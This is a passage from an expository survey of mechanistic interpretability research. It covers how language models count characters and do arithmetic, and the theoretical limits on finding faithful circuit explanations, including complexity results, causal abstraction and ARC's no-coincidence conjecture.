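A curve also makes comparison easier. Several attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when the line is nearly full. In a simplified version, suppose each character is worth 2 degrees on a circle and one head rotates the count by 22 degrees. The match is then best when 11 characters are left. With either 5 or 17 left, the count and the width are 12 degrees apart after the rotation, so the match is cos 12°, or 0.98, in both cases. A second head that rotates the count by 10 degrees distinguishes them, because its match is 1 with 5 characters left and cos 24°, or 0.91, with 17. Claude combines several such heads, and their total separates all the distances that matter.

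Later, the model represents the characters left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place with a line break above one without in 91 per cent of comparisons. Some errors arise because the model sometimes predicts the wrong next word.

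Removing the six dimensions for the character count hurt predictions mainly where a line break came next. Replacing the count with the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also disrupted the line-break prediction by putting the symbols "@@" into ordinary text. Some of the counting heads attend to these symbols, which can mark a starting point in records of changes to computer code, so adding them drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break. Most of the other pairs of characters the researchers tried had a much smaller effect.

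Counting the characters was the most complicated step. Five heads in the first layer each roughly estimate the count by allowing about four characters for each token since the last line break, then adjust for long or short words. Their combined output accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 97 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Claude infers one width from several earlier lines of different lengths, or how it handles words that take more than one token.

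*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-break test on models with public weights. Larger models were not always better at it.

### Why the mechanisms look untidy

One explanation is that a general-purpose network doesn't need a separate, tidy module for each task, because training rewards it for predicting text and many overlapping rules can do that well enough. Nikankin and colleagues tracked Pythia-6.9B from the point in training when it first became good at arithmetic. They found that such rules built up gradually and accounted for most of the model's accuracy throughout, with no sign that they had replaced a tidier method.

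The 28 units in Llama complicate this explanation because they form a fairly compact module. But the module handles addition in general, including months, weekdays and hours as well as plain sums. Llama answers calendar questions using these general addition units and a separate conversion step. The model reuses its parts in an orderly way, but they don't match the tasks as people describe them.

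Another explanation is that the tools split a single representation into several parts. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity a "complexity tax". The ten character-count features and all their interactions describe the model accurately, but one curve and a few rotations describe much the same thing more simply. Similarly, several units in Llama together produce a circle.

Researchers have also used descriptions of the whole mechanism to make successful predictions. After finding one head that compares the count with the width, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that the model must have others. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles only on plain sums, then used them to change the model's answers about months and hours. But they had to intervene ten times more strongly than normal, which suggests that something besides the circles also affects the answer.

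Some of the untidiness comes from the design of transformers, so better tools won't remove it. An attention head can only output weighted combinations of its inputs, so a single head in the first layer produces something close to a straight line, and it takes several heads to make a curve. Researchers found the helix and the counting curve partly because they knew which number to look for. For the parts of the line-break task that involve word meanings, Gurnee and colleagues had only the list of features.

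Tools can also lead to the opposite mistake by making separate things look connected. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activations slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves them slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved Llama's early activations steadily round the circle, its later activations and output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days.

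Adding a clock time rotated the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", had an effect of similar size. The researchers also asked Llama to predict the hour a train leaves. Moving the activations halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

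Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better understood as seven separate states. Part of the step pattern comes from the scores for the names of the days, but a weaker pattern remained when they excluded those scores. Because weekdays are already separate, the result doesn't show that quantities with many more values, such as character counts, also form separate states.

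## Are there limits in principle to how legible a network can be?

Better tools have made some mechanisms in language models look simpler. For example, ten character-count features turned out to be pieces of one curve. Whether tools could eventually make any network legible is partly a mathematical question. Researchers have proved that some searches for explanations take too long in the worst case, and that wrong explanations can pass some popular tests. These results show the limits of particular methods more than limits on how legible networks can be.

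### Searching for a small circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to find various kinds of circuit in ordinary layered networks. One problem is to take a network, a single input and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u units that by itself produces the network's output for that input, or report that none exists.

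Trying every set of units would work, but a network with 50 units has 2⁵⁰ of them, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that tested a million per second would need nearly 36 years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed circuit is easy to check, but a fast method that always finds one would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. ("Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.)

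Removing units one at a time is quick but can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose a network outputs "true" if 2A + B + C is at least 2, and the units A, B and C all equal 1 for a certain input. A alone is enough to produce "true". But if a search removes A first, B and C still add up to 2, so the output stays the same. The search then can't remove B or C without changing the output, so it ends with a two-unit circuit.

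The problem gets harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, because 100 true-or-false inputs allow about 10³⁰ combinations. This version is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Both versions remain hard even for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several standard ways of finding a circuit close to the smallest.

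These are worst-case results, so they show that no fast method works for all networks, including ones designed to be difficult. Trained networks might be easier. The single-input version can be translated into satisfiability, a logic problem that is also NP-complete, but existing software solves many large practical cases of it. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against trained networks having structure that makes the problem easier, because current search methods give inconsistent results. But weak methods could also give inconsistent results on networks that have such structure.

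An easier goal is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit whose removal would break it. One can remove units one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back, which takes at most 50 steps for 50 units. In the example, removing C and then A changes the answer, so A is restored and the final circuit is A and B. This shows that A matters, but not that B is unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal, and suggest that a popular automated method, which also removes one component at a time, is well suited to finding them.

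The smallest circuit is also not always the one a person needs, because they might understand a circuit with a few spare units but not the smallest one. More generally, cryptography lets people write programs whose workings nobody can feasibly read, so no method could make every program legible.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even an unlimited search may not give a single answer. Here is a network that computes exclusive-or with four middle units:

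r = ReLU(x − y), s = ReLU(y − x), p = ReLU(x + y), q = ReLU(x + y − 1).

It answers "true" if r + s + p − 2q is above 0.5.

| x, y | r | s | p | q | r + s + p − 2q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

There are 16 ways to keep some of these units and remove the rest. Six of them give the right answer for every input, and in two of those six, every remaining unit is necessary. One consists of r and s, which compute "x without y, or y without x". The other consists of p and q, which compute "x or y, but not both". The two circuits are equally small and accurate, but they share no units and use different methods. Somebody who found only one of them would misunderstand the network, even though the circuit they found was correct. Removing that circuit from the network wouldn't clearly reveal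 the mistake, because the other one would still give the right answers.

This problem also affects networks that were not built to demonstrate it. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers can find several different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on their method. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a demonstration that many algorithms can match one network. A single algorithm can also match several different parts of a network equally well.

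Researchers usually test whether a circuit is faithful (it behaves like the model), complete (it leaves out nothing relevant) and minimal (it has no unnecessary parts). Niels and Iván, in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, show that a circuit can pass a standard version of all three tests and still contain a smaller circuit that also passes them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports statistical tests of six published circuits. The circuits built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

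How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two circuits always predict the same output, either is enough to predict the output of the intact network. But they may make different predictions about what happens when the network changes. If q stops working in the exclusive-or network, the score for (1, 1) rises to 2 and the network gives the wrong answer. An explanation that mentions only r and s would predict no change.

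Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, which consists of the network's own internal steps. An account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at every layer. By this standard, neither pair of units explains the exclusive-or network, and the right account includes all four. This works well for four units, but a list of every step in a large network would be far too long to read, and people who shorten it in different ways could again end up with different accounts.

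### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers pair each intermediate quantity in the algorithm with a part of the network. They then run the network on two inputs, copy one part's activations from one run into the other, and make the matching swap in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm give the same output for all such swaps, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

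The two-unit network for the larger-number task shows how this can distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. Its units are h₁ = ReLU(a − b) and h₂ = ReLU(b), and its output is their sum. One candidate algorithm calculates how far a exceeds b, or zero if it doesn't, and adds the result to b. Another stores only whether a is larger, then outputs a or b accordingly.

For the inputs 7 and 1, h₁ is 6. Copying this 6 into the run for 9 and 4 makes the network output 6 + 4 = 10. The first algorithm also gives 10, because it adds the copied difference of 6 to 4. The second gives 9, because a is larger in both cases, so the swap changes nothing. So when h₁ is paired with the algorithm's stored quantity, the first algorithm passes this test and the second fails.

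A quantity might be spread over several units, as in the rotated version of this network. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which reversibly translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and translate the result back. For the rotated network, the map is linear because it only has to undo the rotation.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, which makes the test almost meaningless. The main conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that suitable activations in each layer could produce any of the possible outputs.

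The look-up table for the larger-number task shows why. It has one unit for each pair of numbers, which is 1 for its own pair and 0 otherwise, and it never compares the numbers. Suppose we want it to match the algorithm that stores whether a is larger. If we copy "a is not larger" into the run for 9 and 4, the algorithm outputs b, which is 4. The table's unit for this pair normally has the value 1 and an outgoing weight of 9. A complicated enough map can identify the pair and translate the altered state into a value of 4/9 for that unit, so the table also outputs 9 × 4/9 = 4. The map can use this value because the table never produces it by itself, and the other pairs have endless unused values too. The table then counts as implementing the comparing algorithm, even though the map does all the comparing.

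The information condition matters because some algorithms cannot be mapped onto a network that discards information about its input. The two-unit network, for example, gives the activations (0, 9) for both (4, 9) and (3, 9), so it has lost the smaller number. If we copy in "a is larger", the comparing algorithm should output 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, but no map can achieve this from identical activations. Transformers with random weights almost never lose information in this way, at least if we ignore rounding.

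Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. With a complicated nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, which can't do the task. It also matched small trained models that hadn't learned the task, though less well. These experiments go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

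One remedy is to allow only linear maps. For a model with 410 million weights, the success of linear maps followed the model's own progress at the task much more closely. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the relevant features linearly, so the test can't provide independent evidence that it does. Another remedy is to report how complicated a map has to be. For the same model, a map with eight layers gave near-perfect matches throughout training and even before it began, while maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much, a problem researchers also had with probes.

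Testing the map on new cases seems more promising. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, the maps failed. The theorem guarantees only that a matching map exists, and such a map may have to treat every input separately. Requiring a map to work for new names excludes those that merely memorise. The choice of new cases matters, though, because maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

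### When the parts look random

Some methods examine only one part of a network, such as a single weight matrix or the attention pattern, which shows how strongly each position draws on earlier ones. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach on bracket matching. A transformer reads a string of brackets and predicts which brackets can come next. After "[", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]".

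The textbook method for matching brackets keeps a stack, a list of open brackets from which each closing bracket removes the latest one. A transformer can instead find the latest open bracket by spreading its attention evenly over the whole string, though one might expect it to focus on that bracket. Suppose an earlier layer has worked out each bracket's type and nesting depth. The network can then keep a separate total for each combination of type and depth, adding 1 for an opening bracket and subtracting 1 for its partner. In "[()", the two round brackets cancel, leaving only a square bracket at depth 1. A later layer can read off which type of bracket must be closed next from the deepest nonzero total.

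In this method, the attention pattern is equally flat for every string of the same length, so it contains no information about the brackets. Wen and colleagues proved that the condition that matters for two-layer transformers of this general kind is that matched pairs cancel. Many different attention patterns satisfy it.

Training also produced this variety. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from 40 random starting points, and all their models were at least 97 per cent accurate on strings like those in training. They measured the difference between two attention patterns by summing the squared differences between their entries. On one test string, the average difference between trained networks was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the network received position information, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the first layer could output only each bracket's type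 and depth, the average fell to 0.24 in one version, so a more restricted design can make patterns much more consistent.

Wen and colleagues studied the smaller networks that one can make from a large random transformer by setting some of its weights to zero. With high probability, one can make two networks that do different things but share any one chosen weight matrix. This is possible because the large transformer has spare layers that can pass their input along unchanged. Looking at that matrix alone therefore can't show which network it belongs to.

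Wen and colleagues don't rule out readable attention patterns, and their results don't apply to methods that consider the whole network. Their own analysis is one such method, and "matched brackets cancel" is a short description of something the parts do together. This description was also useful. When they added a penalty that encouraged cancellation, networks did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training.

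A simplified copy of a whole network can also mislead researchers if it matches the original only on the inputs they tested. Suppose a bracket network keeps totals for four levels of nesting, but researchers study it only on strings with at most two. They could delete the totals for levels three and four, and the simpler network would still agree with the original on every string they tried. But it would fail on "[ [ (", because it has nowhere to record the round bracket.

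Adolfi and colleagues use their complexity results to explain part of this problem, which Friedman and others had observed in experiments. It is much easier to establish that a stand-in agrees with the network on a given set of inputs than on all inputs, so practical methods tend to find stand-ins that meet only the easier standard. These stand-ins may be wrong about unfamiliar inputs, where safety tests are also weakest. The results don't rule out a faithful simple version.

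### Does every striking regularity have a reason?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a principle that supports the opposite view: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were threes, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if it wasn't a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (February 2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about logic circuits.

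The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit C takes in and outputs 3n binary digits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

It would be an extraordinary coincidence for a random-looking circuit to have P. If n is 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, about a million. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none is roughly e^(−1,024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every digit, an input that ends in ten zeros gives an output that ends in ten ones.

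The conjecture is that a fast checking program V exists, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with P, some advice makes V accept, and its length is at most some fixed power of the circuit's size;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation but doesn't have to be a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack P. For example, a circuit might leave its first n digits unchanged and scramble the rest. The inputs that end in n zeros then give only 2ⁿ different endings, so there are 2ⁿ separate chances for P to fail instead of 2²ⁿ, and the probability of P rises to about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept this structure as a reason for P, even though many circuits with it lack P.

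If V could never accept a circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Allowing V to be wrong about a few circuits makes the conjecture much weaker.

ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 for every input, but this was uninteresting because V could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs. But counterexamples to P are so rare in a random circuit that finding one takes about 2ⁿ tries, which is infeasible when n is 100.

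The principle doesn't cover every coincidence. Hilton gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1 per cent chance of happening. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should happen by chance. Only a number much larger than that would need an explanation.

The evidence for the conjecture is mostly intuitive. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports that in some experiments small circuits with property P had very obvious structure. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for hidden structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

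ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network's low loss is a striking regularity that random weights would almost never produce. If such regularities always have reasons, there should be a reason for the low loss too. ARC has said that if the conjecture were disproved, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and look for a new research direction.

A proof of the conjecture would still fall far short of showing that networks can be made legible. ARC doesn't expect people to understand the advice, and V might even accept advice that doesn't describe any structure. The conjecture also concerns only whether good advice exists, not whether anyone can find it. ARC has not found an adequate explanation even for its network with 432 weights.

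### Are the obstacles permanent?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the optimistic view most directly in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. People might need a lot of time, good explanations and tools to extend their memory. On this view, today's difficulties come from missing concepts and methods, which researchers can develop.

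The main threat to the principle is the possibility of alien concepts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term for ideas that a network relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien. Most people have never thought of numbers as points on several circles at once, but they can learn to, and then they can understand how some networks do modular addition. Nobody has shown that a trained network depends on a concept people could never learn, although it is unclear what evidence would show this.

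Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. They offer the principle as a conjecture without arguing for it, and they leave others to define the class of systems it covers. The comparison also leaves out the hardest part, because simulating a network step by step isn't the same as understanding it.

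None of the results about circuits, alignment maps or attention patterns rules out a short, accurate account of a particular trained network, and researchers have found parts of such accounts for modular addition and bracket matching. But even if a full account exists, researchers may find it too late for it to be useful. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and how well people understand how they do it may widen as models grow.
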